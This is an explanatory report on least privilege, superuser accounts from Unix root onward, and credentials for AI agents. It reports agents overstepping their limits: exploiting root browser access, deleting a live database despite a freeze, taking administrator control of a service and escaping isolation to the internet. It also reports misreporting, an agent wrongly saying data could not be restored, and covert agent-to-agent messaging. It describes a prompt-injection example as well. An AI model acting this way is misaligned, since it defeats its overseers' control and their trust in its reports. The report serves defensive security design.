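# Least privilege and centralised administrative access for autonomous software agents

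## Accounts, permissions and software agents

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may read, change or run what. Nearly every shared computer system does this through accounts, and most also keep one account that is exempt from the ordinary checks, called the superuser, or root on Unix. Least privilege is the opposite idea, that each person and program should hold only the permissions its job needs. Both ideas are about half a century old. The newest account holders are language models that companies have, in the past few years, connected to mail, files, databases and payment systems and allowed to choose their own actions towards a goal. Engineers call these programs agents, and somebody has to decide how much access each one gets, for how long, and who can take it away.

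### Principals, permissions and the access matrix

A principal is a person, program or agent to which a system can grant permissions and attribute actions. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls it "the unit of accountability". If three clerks share one login, the system treats them as one principal, and its log cannot show which of them deleted a file.

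A permission allows one kind of operation on one resource, so reading a folder and writing to it require two permissions. A credential is a secret or token, such as a password or key, that lets its holder use certain permissions. Opening a file after logging in involves two checks. Authentication establishes who is making the request. Authorisation determines whether that principal may open the file, which a valid password does not establish.

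The usual way to write all this down is the access matrix, which goes back to the abstract models in Lampson's *Protection* (1971). Take a small firm's accounts department, with a clerk named Ana, a program that copies data every night, and an agent that sorts incoming invoices:

| | Invoice mailbox | Payments ledger | Backup store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, the clerk | read, send | read, write | none |
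| Backup program | read | read | read, write |
| Invoice agent | read | none | none |

In an access matrix, each row shows what one principal may do, and each column shows who may access one resource. Many systems store the columns, attaching an access control list to each file or mailbox. Others store the rows as capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that let the holder use the object they name, with no other proof needed.

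The matrix can understate what a principal can do. Suppose the backup program gives last night's copy of any file to any program that requests it. The agent has no permission on the ledger, but it can request the copy and read every payment. (The backup program is then a "confused deputy", using its own access on behalf of a caller that lacks it.) A principal's effective authority is everything it can cause to happen, directly or through other programs, so the agent's effective authority includes reading the ledger. Similarly, many services send password-reset links by email, so a program with only "read" permission on a mailbox may be able to take over other accounts that use that address.

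Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, faulted earlier analyses for assuming that access control depends only on the recorded arrangement of permissions. What programs do with their permissions also matters, and can either widen or narrow access. For example, if a backup program gives copies of the ledger only to Ana, the agent cannot get the ledger through that program, even though the agent's own permissions have not changed.

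### The principles of 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, three of which matter most here. *Security Design Principles* (2012) traces the list to five principles that Saltzer had drawn a year earlier from Multics, an early time-sharing system whose builders put great effort into security.

Least privilege is the best known of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles. It holds that every program and user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks. A backup program, for example, needs to read the payments ledger but not write to it, so a bug or break-in there may leak payments but cannot alter them. Someone still has to work out what the job is and what it requires, which takes an afternoon for a backup program.

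Complete mediation means that every access to every object is checked. This is difficult to build, partly because systems store earlier decisions to save time. If a ledger approved Ana's access on Friday and stored that decision, it will still let her in after she moves to another department on Monday. A Portland State University course page, *Access Control and Authorization*, warns against reusing an old decision after the underlying authority has changed. Mediation is also incomplete if another path bypasses the check, as the backup program's copies bypassed the ledger's permissions.

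Separation of privilege is the idea that a lock requiring two keys is safer than a lock requiring one. The standard example is a bank's safe-deposit box, which opens only with both the customer's key and the bank's. The firm could apply the same rule to large payments by requiring both Ana and her manager to approve them, so that a mistake or fraud by one of them would not be enough to send the money. The protection depends on the keys being independent, so keeping both in the same drawer removes most of the benefit.

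### How an agent uses a tool

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe agents as AI models that work on a user's behalf by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a mail search, a database query or a web browser. The model itself only produces output, usually text. A surrounding program, the runtime, turns some of that output into action. For the invoice agent, one pass through the loop goes like this:

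1. A request arrives. Ana asks for a list of this week's unpaid invoices, and the runtime passes her words to the model along with descriptions of the available tools.
2. The model picks a tool and writes a structured call: search the invoice mailbox for messages since Monday.
3. The tool contacts the mail server and presents a credential. The model need not see the credential at all.
4. The mail server checks the credential and allows or refuses the search.
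5. The result, here a batch of messages, returns to the model, which either picks another tool or answers Ana.

One sentence from a user can set off many such passes. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent email, summarise what happened and save the summary. The model works out from this goal that it needs access to search the mail, retrieve messages and write a file.

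Developers created 177,436 agent tools between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to tools and data, according to a count cited in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026). MCP's initial design had no authentication, as South (2025) notes in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation. MCP now relies mainly on OAuth, a web standard that lets a user approve a limited token for another program instead of giving it a password. After an agent has identified itself to an MCP server, the server must log in to the final service on the agent's behalf. When South wrote, this step was still improvised, often with custom code.

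In step 4, the mail server can find a credential valid and still have no evidence that Ana wanted this particular message sent. An OAuth token carries "scopes", short labels for what its holder may do. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as email.send permits sending mail but doesn't specify the recipient or the task. A static API key, a long-lived password for programs, usually carries even less information. *Back to the Future*, a staff post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that anyone who obtains the key can call the service.

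### Whose authority the agent uses

The agent can get its authority at one of two steps in the loop. It can get it from Ana at step 1 and work with her access, or at step 3 it can use an identity that the firm has issued to it, with its own credential and its own row in the matrix. The choice makes a large difference in this example. If Ana gave the agent her password, it would have the permissions in her row, including write access to the ledger, which it doesn't need to sort invoices.

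People still give agents their logins. NIST says this is common with both personal and work accounts, and finds much the same problem with agents that run on someone's own computer under that person's local account. The agent gets all of the person's access, and the log records its actions as the person's. South calls this impersonation and contrasts it with delegation, in which the agent proves which part of the user's authority it has received and remains identifiable as a separate party. Delegation requires the agent software to authenticate itself and the user to log in and approve what the agent may do.

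Giving an agent its own identity makes the log more accurate, but it can also let people get around their own permissions. If a whole office shares an agent that can read the ledger, a colleague without access to the ledger can ask the agent what is in it. Preventing this requires checking both the person's and the agent's permissions on every request, and South found no popular protocol for agents shared by people with different permissions. Some agents also switch between working for a user and working independently.

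Real deployments often have more parties than Ana and one agent. Surapani and colleagues, in a review of 89 sources, arrange them in five layers. The first is the human user, the source of legitimate authority. The second is the operator, the organisation that configures the agent, chooses its tools and supplies its credentials; it may forbid things that the user asks for. The third is the orchestrator, the main agent, which plans the work and may give parts of it to sub-agents in the fourth layer. The fifth consists of the tool endpoints, such as mail servers and databases, where the action takes effect. In a well-built system, authority narrows as it passes down the layers and never widens, a property called attenuation. The layers describe who holds authority from whom, but an actual network of agents may branch and merge rather than form a single chain. They provide a vocabulary for locating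 failures, and the review does not present them as a tested design.

### Prompt injection

Strangers can often write to the tool endpoint at the bottom of the chain of authority. Anyone can send mail to the invoice mailbox, for example. Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads some material and wrongly follows text in it as an instruction. An attacker might send an invoice containing a line that tells the assistant to forward the week's correspondence to an outside address. At step 5, that line reaches the model in the same stream of text as Ana's request, and the model may act on it. The attacker needs no password and little technical skill. If the agent has permission to send mail, the server accepts its valid credential and the correspondence leaves the firm. Under the matrix above, the agent can only read, so the server refuses. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat injection as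 a way around authorisation, in which content from the bottom layer is acted on with the authority of the user at the top. Telling the agent to ignore all outside instructions would not solve the problem, because useful work depends on following some of them. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a tool's documentation is itself outside text that changes what an agent does. They distinguish harmful cases from useful ones by where the text came from and how far it shifts the task.

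Training can make models propose fewer unauthorised actions. Surapani and colleagues consider it a worthwhile first filter, but it is a poor final one. Christodorescu and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that acts as gatekeeper and correctly refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time. An attacker who can keep trying will look for the other 1%. Both papers conclude that the model's choice of a tool should count only as a proposal, and that an enforcement point outside the agent should allow or refuse each requested action. This is again complete mediation, with the check placed where the text the model has been reading cannot influence it.

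### Why an agent's needs change from task to task

An enforcement point still needs a rule to apply, and for ordinary software someone can write that rule in advance. An Android app generally performs a fixed set of tasks. Its developer selects permissions from a list that the operating system's makers provide, the user sees them, and an analyst can inspect the code to check whether the app needs them all.

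An agent has no such fixed code to inspect. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks a browser agent to report that work is done by commenting on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. Under least privilege, the agent can open that issue and write in its comment box, but it cannot access the rest of GitLab or anything else in the developer's browser session. If the developer then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs to read but not write. The system could erase the agent's context and derive new permissions from the new request, which is secure but discards what the agent has learned. If the system keeps the context, it has to derive the new permissions while the context contains text that strangers may have written.

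The easiest approach is to grant an agent in advance all the access that any likely task could require. Most of that access then goes unused on most tasks, but an attacker whose injection succeeds can use all of it. The agent's access also tends to grow. Surapani and colleagues describe how an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain tools for email, files or payments, so that it can do more without anyone deploying new code. They recommend a fresh approval whenever the set of tools changes.

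There is some disagreement about how new these problems are. NIST presents shared logins, long-lived keys and overly broad access as problems that identity specialists have fought for decades, and urges firms to start with the standards they already have. South partly agrees, saying that OAuth works well when an agent operates inside one organisation while its user is present, but may fall short when agents work unattended or across organisations. The older standards seem adequate for establishing which agent is calling and on whose behalf, but they help much less with deciding what access an agent needs for a job that someone has just described in ordinary English.

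The standards bodies have not settled how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), put that question to the public in February. The NCCoE has since released a summary of the replies, but its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI), still lists the project as soliciting comments.

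## The all-powerful administrator account

The system grants the superuser's requests without checking permissions, so the superuser needs no row in the access matrix. Unix programmers wrote this exemption in two lines of code. The administrator roles in Windows, cloud services and Kubernetes follow the same pattern but cover many more machines.

### Root, su and set-user-ID

Unix began around 1970 as a small operating system at Bell Laboratories. The *UNIX Programmer's Manual* (Thompson and Ritchie, 1971) listed just four people to consult in case of difficulty. Each user had a number, and each file carried its owner's number and six permission bits: read and write for the owner, read and write for everyone else, one bit that made the file executable, and the set-user-ID bit, described below.

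The manual also describes su, a command that turns its user into the superuser, "who has all sorts of marvelous powers". The user typed su followed by a password. If the password was right, su started a new shell (the program that reads typed commands) under the superuser's number; otherwise it printed "Sorry".

*Early UNIX file permission oddity* (Toomey, 2008) reprints code from the August 1973 Unix kernel, the core of the operating system, that contains the exemption. The function that decides whether a user may open a file first compares the user's number with zero. If they match, it grants access without reading the file's owner or permission bits. The later Berkeley version of Unix has the same test in *vfs_vnops.c*, where it also comes before the permission check. "Root" is the customary name for user zero, but any account with that number has the same power.

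Besides opening files, only the superuser in 1971 could change a running program's user number, set the system clock or alter the recorded date of a file's last change. Any user could mount a removable disk, meaning attach it so that its contents became part of the file system, but Thompson and Ritchie noted under "bugs" that they ought to restrict this to the superuser. In *On the Security of UNIX*, Ritchie (1977) explained that a user could prepare a disk containing a copy of su that required no password, and then mount it. The only easy fix he saw was to forbid ordinary users from mounting disks. Because Unix had only two levels of authority, an operation too dangerous for everybody had to be reserved for the superuser.

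### One password change

Ordinary users still needed some of those reserved operations. *The UNIX Time-Sharing System* (Ritchie and Thompson, 1974) describes a solution, the set-user-ID bit. When a program file has this bit on, anyone who runs the program gets the user number of the file's owner, for that program only. The paper's example is making a directory. Every directory must contain an entry for itself and one for its parent, so Unix let only the superuser create an empty one. The superuser therefore owned the command that made directories, and the command had its set-user-ID bit on. It checked that the caller was entitled to a new directory, created one and filled in the two entries.

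Changing a password is a more familiar case. Suppose Ana, the clerk from the accounts department, has user number 104 on the firm's Unix machine. In the traditional layout, one file holds a line for each user with a name, an encrypted password and a user number. Everyone may read this file, but only root may write to it. Ana wants to change one item on her own line, and Unix permissions apply to whole files. If she could write to the file, she could also change her manager's password, or replace her own 104 with 0 and become root. So the change goes through a program named passwd:

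1. Ana types passwd. Root owns the program file, and its set-user-ID bit is on.
2. The kernel starts the program with two user numbers. The real number, 104, identifies the person who is logged in. The effective number, 0, determines what the program may access. The manual page *getuid(II)* (1974) gives this distinction and notes that it lets such programs find out who invoked them.
3. The program reads the real number and finds the matching line in the password file.
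4. It prompts for the old password, encrypts what Ana types and compares the result with the stored version.
5. It prompts for the new password, encrypts it and writes the changed line. The kernel finds an effective number of 0 and allows the write.
6. The program ends, and its authority ends with it. Ana's shell still runs as 104.

Between steps 2 and 6, the kernel would have let this program rewrite any line in the file or delete every file on the disk. Only the program's own code, at steps 3 and 4, restricts Ana to her own line. The program needs permission to change only a few characters, but it runs with the effective authority of root.

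Set-user-ID does not require root. Any user could set the bit on their own program, and Ritchie's example is a game that keeps its players' scores in a file. The game's sponsor owns both the program and the score file. Players can update the scores by playing but cannot edit the file directly, and a flaw in the game exposes only the sponsor's files. This approximates least privilege quite well. But Unix reserved many operations for root, and a system program that needed any one of them generally had to run as root, which gave it access to all of them.

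Thompson and Ritchie also saw that if users could give their files away freely, someone could write a malicious program, turn on its set-user-ID bit and make root the owner. The 1971 system therefore refused to change the owner of a file with that bit on.

### The contrast with Multics

Multics, which Bell Laboratories had worked on before Unix, divided authority more finely. In the design document *System Administration* (1969), a system administrator registers each project and sets the scope of privileges for that project's own administrator, who can then manage its users. Saltzer's *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* describes access control lists and a hierarchy of control over who could change them. Each segment, roughly a file, had its own list of users and groups, whereas Unix in 1971 distinguished only the owner from everybody else.

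According to *Multics Data Security*, someone with access to a high-level directory could force a way into any segment beneath it by altering each access control list on the way down. A Multics administrator near the top of the hierarchy therefore had nearly as much effective authority as root on Unix. But the administrator had to change the lists first and then pass the ordinary access check, and each new entry stayed in its list until someone removed it. Root can read a private file without changing its permissions.

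Dividing authority among people also did not reduce the amount of software that everyone had to trust. The central Multics supervisor contained about 54,000 lines of code, written by at least a hundred programmers, and a mistake in any line could in principle defeat the access control lists. Unix was small enough for a one-line test for user zero to suit it. Ritchie and Thompson reported that it occupied 42K bytes, ran on hardware costing as little as $40,000, and had taken less than two person-years to write, including the main system software.

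### From one computer to thousands

Ritchie and Thompson counted about 40 Unix installations in 1974. A root password governed one computer, perhaps with a few dozen people using it.

Early personal computers had no accounts, so whoever sat at the keyboard was in effect the superuser. Windows 95 let several people keep separate settings, but each still controlled the whole machine. Windows NT introduced proper administrator accounts, but the default account on home versions up to Windows XP was an administrator, so a malicious attachment opened from it could change almost anything. Since Vista, Windows has shown a prompt before a program runs with full privileges.

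A local Windows administrator account is meant to control only one computer. But many firms installed all their computers from one master copy and left the same administrator password on each, so anyone who learned the password for one computer could use it on the others. Microsoft later released a tool that gives each computer a different password.

A Windows domain is a group of computers that share a central directory of accounts. When a computer joins, the directory's Domain Admins group automatically becomes part of that computer's own administrators group. Anyone with a domain administrator's credential can then control every computer in the domain, and also the servers that authenticate everyone else. The domain might have thirty computers in Ana's firm and tens of thousands in a multinational.

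Cloud administrator accounts are not limited to a fixed number of machines. An account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing, starts with a root user tied to the email address used to open it. The root user has full access to the account's virtual machines, databases, stored files and backups, and can delete them all or create more. It has no login on the individual machines, but it can copy a machine's disk, attach the copy to another machine and read the contents. A company with many accounts can use a central account to restrict the root users of most of them, but those restrictions do not apply to the central account's own root user.

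Kubernetes is software that runs programs across a group of machines, called a cluster. Its cluster-admin role permits any operation on anything in the cluster. That includes starting a program with full access to the machine it runs on, so the role in effect gives root access to every machine in a cluster, and Kubernetes supports clusters of up to 5,000 machines. Kubernetes also has a built-in group, system:masters, that closely resembles user zero. Its members skip the authorisation check, so removing their roles does not reduce their access.

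### The case for a single role

Ritchie and Thompson explained that the superuser was exempt so that programs could dump and reload the file system "without unwanted interference from the protection system". A backup program that obeyed everyone's permissions would miss files that users had made private. Restoring the disk also requires recreating files that belong to other people, which an ordinary account cannot do.

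Repair is more urgent when the permissions themselves are wrong. If the only other administrator of an AWS account revokes his own access by mistake, the root user can log in and restore it. Without an account like this, one mistaken permission change could lock everyone out permanently. Many organisations keep the credentials for such an account locked away for emergencies and use accounts with fewer permissions for everything else.

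A single role is also simple. *Planning Your Trusted IRIX/CMW System*, a manual for a high-security version of Unix, compares running that system with and without a superuser. The superuser option offers simple, flexible administration because administrators need not work out which privileges each command requires and which of them a program will pass on. This matters because a system with dozens of separate privileges has dozens of settings that can be wrong, and a mistake can stop legitimate work, such as running the payroll, or let in an intruder.

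Clear responsibility is another advantage of having a single administrator. If one person runs the mail server, everybody knows whom to call when it breaks. If three administrators divide the work, each may lack permission to fix the fault and may reasonably think it belongs to someone else. The benefit depends on one person having the role, and it mostly disappears once ten people share it.

Quick response may have mattered most in the early years. Unix set no limit on each user's disk space, and Ritchie published a short loop that would stop the machine by endlessly creating nested directories. He called the system "essentially defenseless" against such abuse. Someone had to notice the problem, identify the user and act, which an administrator with root could do at once. Ritchie reported that such trouble was rare at Bell Laboratories, but added that they had not faced malicious users and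 had plenty of spare capacity. Their experience is therefore weak evidence about a server on the open internet.

These are good reasons to let someone obtain full authority occasionally, but much weaker reasons to give it to a mail program that runs all day.

### What the single role costs

Ritchie acknowledged the weakness of his own design, writing that the notion of a superuser is "a theoretical, and usually practical, blemish" on any protection scheme. His main example was an old version of the mail command. Root owned the command and its set-user-ID bit was on, so that it could deliver mail even to people who had closed their directories to other users. It added each message to a file named .mail in the recipient's directory.

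An attacker with no special access could use this to log in as root. He wrote a password-file entry for an account with the superuser's user ID. In a directory open to everyone, he created a link named .mail that pointed to the real password file, then mailed the entry to that address. The mail command, running as root, followed the link and added the entry to the password file, which let him log in as the superuser. The mail command was another confused deputy, with authority over the whole machine.

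Sendmail, for many years the most widely used mail server on the internet, had the same weakness on a far larger scale. It usually ran as root because it had to accept connections on a network port that Unix reserved for root and write to users' mailboxes. It therefore had root's permissions while reading complicated messages from strangers. In March 2003 its developers fixed a flaw in the code that interpreted message headers. With one crafted email, a sender with no account on the machine could gain root control of a typical installation. The email could also pass intact through a mail server that lacked the flaw and reach a vulnerable one behind it. Later mail servers divide the work among several processes, most of which have few permissions.

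An all-powerful account also puts no limit on the damage from honest mistakes. Suppose a script at Ana's firm deletes everything in the folder named in a setting, and one night the setting is blank. On Unix, the command may then apply to the top of the file system. If the script runs under Ana's account, the kernel refuses nearly every deletion and she loses her own files. If it runs as root, it deletes everything on the machine, and if a domain or cluster administrator has scheduled it everywhere, it does the same to every other machine. According to the Trusted IRIX manual, the disadvantage of keeping a superuser is that an administrator can easily make a mistake that results in a security failure.

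Early Unix relied mostly on reminders to keep superusers careful. By October 1973, the manual page *su(VIII)* had added "(and correspondingly dangerous)" to its account of the superuser's marvellous powers. The Seventh Edition page, *su(1)* in the UNIX Programmer's Manual, explains that the shell changes its prompt to # to remind the superuser of his responsibilities. Thompson and Ritchie kept the reboot command outside the usual directory so that people would be less likely to run it by accident or out of curiosity. Such reminders may help a careful person at a keyboard, but they have no effect on a script.

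Because su required root's own password, everyone who administered the machine had to know it, and they all had the same user number after logging in. A log entry could show that user zero deleted a file, but not which administrator did it, the same problem the firm had with the three clerks' shared login. When one administrator leaves, the others must also change the password everywhere. Sudo, a later command, improves on this by asking for the person's own password and recording the command. But if the command opens a root shell, the ordinary sudo log shows only that the shell opened, not what the administrator typed in it.

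Even an accurate log is of limited value if someone whose misconduct it records can edit it. Root can write to any ordinary file on the machine, including the logs, and the attacker in Ritchie's mail example finishes by cleaning up the evidence. Sending logs promptly to a computer with different administrators helps, as do logs built to reveal tampering. Encrypting files does not fully protect them from a dishonest administrator because, as Ritchie pointed out, the user still trusts the administrator not to install a version of the encryption command that saves every password typed into it.

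### Dividing the administrator's job in the 1980s

The US Department of Defense took up these problems in its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, first published in August 1983 and made a departmental standard in December 1985. The criteria graded computer systems from D, the lowest, through the C and B classes to A1. From class B2 upwards, a system had to support separate operator and administrator functions.

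*A Guide to Understanding Trusted Facility Management* (Gligor, 1989), written for the National Computer Security Center, explains the requirement to separate operator and administrator functions. Operators start and shut down the system, mount disks, handle printed output and recover users' files after a crash. Administrators define what users may access, configure the system and manage its audit records. If both groups use the same commands and data, the organisation must trust every operator as much as an administrator, and a break-in through either function exposes the whole system. Separation can, for example, let operators read the security settings but not change them.

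The main purpose of the separation was to contain bad code, though it was also intended to give some protection against malicious administrators. Any program that runs with administrative privileges can alter the data the system uses to make security decisions. The guide therefore required systems to prevent administrators and operators from running untrusted programs with those privileges. One approach was to give each of them a second, ordinary account for all other work. Untrusted code that ran while an administrator was reading mail, for example, would then have only the ordinary account's permissions. At B2, however, the separation restricted only operators, since an administrator could always log in as an operator.

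Class B3 also required the system to identify the functions of a security administrator. Staff could use those functions only after taking a distinct action that the system could record. The role could include other work only if it was essential to doing the security job effectively.

Gligor recommended going further, with separate roles for the system programmer, security administrator, auditor, account administrator and two grades of operator. Separating the auditor addresses the problem of altered logs, because a security administrator who also controls the audit records can misuse his authority and then erase the evidence. Gligor called this arrangement obviously undesirable but acknowledged that the criteria did not forbid it. He also noted that systems staffed in shifts must not force people to share a role's password, because sharing would remove individual accountability.

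This scheme does not entirely eliminate the superuser. The system programmer, who installs and repairs the trusted software, can also perform the functions of all the other roles. Some of this person's actions are missing from the audit log because they take place before the audit programs have loaded. Gligor proposed confining the role to maintenance where possible, and doing the work on a separate development machine or one from which staff had removed the users' data. Normal operation would then involve no all-powerful role, but somebody would still need one to repair the trusted software.

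The requirement applied only to the upper classes, so a vendor could earn any rating from C1 to B1 with an undivided superuser. Some later Unix systems offered the option of dividing the superuser's powers. In the no-superuser mode of Trusted IRIX, an account named root still exists, but its user ID carries no privilege and each power has to be assigned separately. *Secure system management*, IBM's guidance for its AIX version of Unix, recommends working through three roles (security officer, system administrator and system operator) and leaving the all-encompassing root privilege unused.

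## How broad access becomes riskier when many agents use it

An organisation can tightly restrict its root account and still recreate much of root's power through ordinary permissions. One agent gets its user's login because that is quick to set up. Another gets a credential that a dozen programs already use. Each grant looks reasonable by itself, but after a year of such grants, an agent that reads text from outsiders may be able to access most of the company's systems.

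### How access builds up

Agents get broad access most directly by inheriting everything their user can do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where developers keep their projects in folders called repositories. If the developer gives the assistant an older type of access token, it can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the developer can access. But summarising one project's open issues requires only two read-only tools in one repository. The paper cites a report in which text injected into a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

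A newer kind of token, limited to reading that one repository, would have prevented the leak. But it would also have blocked the developer's next job, repairing a failed build, because that involves writing code.

Authority also accumulates when many programs share one service credential, because the credential must cover everything that any of them needs. If the invoice agent reads mail and a payroll agent writes to the ledger, a credential that serves both lets the invoice agent write to the ledger. Sharing a credential also makes a misbehaving program harder to stop, because revoking the credential halts all the others too, and whoever is on duty may hesitate to do that in the middle of a payroll run.

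A third route is to let many people use one agent. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of tests by the company's AI red team, staff who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. The most common fault was that nothing controlled who could use the agent. The team found multiple agents that held individual users' credentials but responded to any authorised user of the internal network. A colleague could therefore act with somebody else's access, and the testers could often collect the credentials and use them elsewhere. Agents that ignored unauthorised people were much harder to attack. NVIDIA doesn't give the number of agents it tested, so this is evidence about the kind of fault and not about how common it is. (One of the remedies it names, a sandbox called OpenShell, is its own.)

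Finally, permissions granted for a trial often remain after it ends. Suppose Ana's firm tries out the invoice agent for two weeks, and the engineer gives it an administrator role because nobody yet knows what it will need. The office comes to rely on the agent, and the engineer moves to another job. Anyone who now removes permissions from the role risks breaking a working service, with no visible benefit if they succeed. Unused permissions cause no error messages or complaints. Parkinson and colleagues similarly explain that excess authority persists because the people and programs holding it never use most of it.

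These routes can combine. The agent with the leftover administrator role may later serve the whole office, or pass its access on to sub-agents, without anyone having to approve the combined access.

### How much access goes unused

Parkinson and colleagues report that one vendor's analysis of several cloud platforms found that identities (the accounts of people and programs) used only 1% of their permissions. Microsoft published the same figure in its 2023 report on cloud permissions risks. Microsoft then sold a product for finding and removing unused permissions, so it benefited from reporting that most permissions go unused, though this doesn't make the figure wrong.

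The 1% figure also depends on how one counts permissions. A cloud platform divides its services into thousands of separate operations, and an administrator role includes them all. A full-time administrator who used 100 of 10,000 operations would score 1%. Some unused permissions are also necessary. A firm may restore a database from backup only once in three years, but it still needs someone who can do so. The figure is good evidence that roles are far wider than daily work requires, but it doesn't follow that a firm could safely remove the other 99%.

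The other widely repeated figure, that 99.8% of GitHub workflows had too many privileges, has a better source, an academic study. A workflow is a script that GitHub runs automatically, for example to test new code. *Characterizing the Security of GitHub CI Workflows*, which Koishybayev and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2022, examined 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories. It found that nearly all could write to the repository when they should have had read-only access.

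The 99.8% figure is so high mostly because GitHub gave workflows write access by default and hardly any authors restricted it. In February 2023, GitHub made read-only access the default for new organisations and new personal repositories, while existing ones kept their settings. The figure is a poor estimate for workflows written today, but it illustrates well how rarely people reduce access they didn't ask for.

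Both figures describe accounts and scripts that predate agents, not agents themselves. Many agents now get their access from those accounts and scripts.

### When an agent uses the spare permissions

Excess access has been tolerable partly because most people never go looking for it. A clerk who has permission to delete the customer database, but no reason to, probably doesn't know she has it. An ordinary script is even safer because it runs only the commands its author wrote.

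Agents are more likely than people to look for access they can use. In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes an agent in training that had to publish a post on a test social media site and make it show a specified last-updated time. The interface had no way to set the time, so the agent explored its environment, found that its browser was running with root privileges, and used them to change the time. Nobody had attacked the agent or injected anything. The training process then rewarded it for completing the task, which would tend to encourage similar behaviour. OpenAI found that this sort of probing did increase over part of a training run for one of its research models.

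A more damaging case involved Replit, whose coding agent builds and runs applications for its customers. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no further changes without his permission. It still deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried the restore function himself and it worked.

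The public account comes mainly from Lemkin's posts and from replies by Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, who called the deletion unacceptable. Lemkin also published the agent's explanation that it had panicked. This explanation is weak evidence, because a language model asked why it did something will produce a plausible answer whether or not it is true.

It is easier to establish what the agent could access than why it deleted the data. The agent needed a database it could freely change and break for development work, and the same access reached the live data. Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in the conversation and nothing outside the agent enforced it, so the database accepted the deletion like any other valid command. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which customers could plan with the agent without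 letting it change anything. The separation would have protected the live data even if the agent had behaved the same way.

### Two hundred agents

Lemkin's case involved one agent and one database. To see what changes with numbers, suppose Ana's firm has grown and now runs 200 agents, which between them need 1,000 resources such as mailboxes, folders and database tables. On any given day, each agent has a 0.1% chance of being misdirected, whether by an injected instruction or by its own error. A resource counts as exposed if a misdirected agent can reach it that day, even if the agent does nothing to it. (The 0.1% is invented for the example.)

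A single agent would go wrong on about one day in 1,000. If the firm's 200 agents fail independently, the probability that all of them stay on course on any given day is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.819. The chance that at least one goes wrong is therefore about 18%, so this would happen every five or six days on average.

If all the agents share a credential that reaches all 1,000 resources, one misdirected agent exposes everything. The expected exposure is 0.181 × 1,000, or about 181 resources a day.

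Suppose instead that each agent has its own credential for 5 resources, with no overlap. On average 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 agents go wrong each day, and each exposes 5 resources, so the expected exposure is 0.2 × 5 = 1 resource a day. Only one agent can endanger any particular resource, compared with 200 under the shared credential. With the shared credential, every agent the firm adds also increases the danger to all of its data.

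This calculation assumed that the agents fail independently. Suppose instead that a single cause, such as a faulty update to the model they all use or a malicious instruction in a document they all read, misdirects all 200 at once, again with a 0.1% chance each day. The misdirected agents would then hold 200 separate credentials that together give access to everything.

| Credentials | Failures | Expected exposure per day | Chance that all 1,000 are exposed in one day |
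|---|---|---|---|
| One shared | Independent | about 181 | about 18% |
| Separate | Independent | 1 | practically zero |
| One shared | One common cause | 1 | 0.1% |
| Separate | One common cause | 1 | 0.1% |

The shared credential looks better in the third row only because 200 separate chances of trouble have become one. For separate credentials, the average stays at 1 whether or not the failures are independent. But the probability of their worst day, when all 200 agents go wrong, rises from 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰ with independent failures to 1 in 1,000 with a common cause.

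Real agents presumably fail sometimes alone and sometimes together. If each agent's 0.1% chance of failure is made up of a 0.09% chance of failing alone and a 0.01% chance of failing with all the others, separate credentials still reduce the expected exposure from about 165 resources to 1. But the firm should also expect all its resources to be exposed at once about every 27 years, instead of practically never.

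Separation therefore helps only to the extent that failures are independent, and this applies to credentials as well as agents. If the firm keeps all 200 credentials in one store that any agent can read, a single misdirected agent can collect them all. The firm is then back in the first row of the table, even though each credential is still narrow.

### Shared access in OpenAI's tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models ran without the safeguards used in OpenAI's public products. Each agent had its own isolated environment, but OpenAI had designed many of these environments to use the same credential to fetch software packages from an internal service.

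The credential let agents store files as well as fetch packages. In May, agents in training runs began using it to leave notes for one another, without exploiting any flaw. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited a flaw in the service, which gave the shared credential administrator access. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, observes that the service had become a package supplier, a target and the agents' shared memory at the same time.

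The agents had a common cause of failure too. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of them may be impossible. Those tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. Agents were also more likely to join in the longer they had to work. Many copies of the same models therefore got stuck in similar ways and tended towards the same behaviour. An agent that found a way around a control could also post it for the rest, so in the example above, one agent's failure would raise the chance of another's.

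After finding that agents had taken control of the service, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work on 5 and 6 July. The agents could still reach the service, and on 8 July they built a new message board out of its directory names. The same day, agents got past the controls that isolated them and reached the public internet.

### The permissions the agents found at Hugging Face

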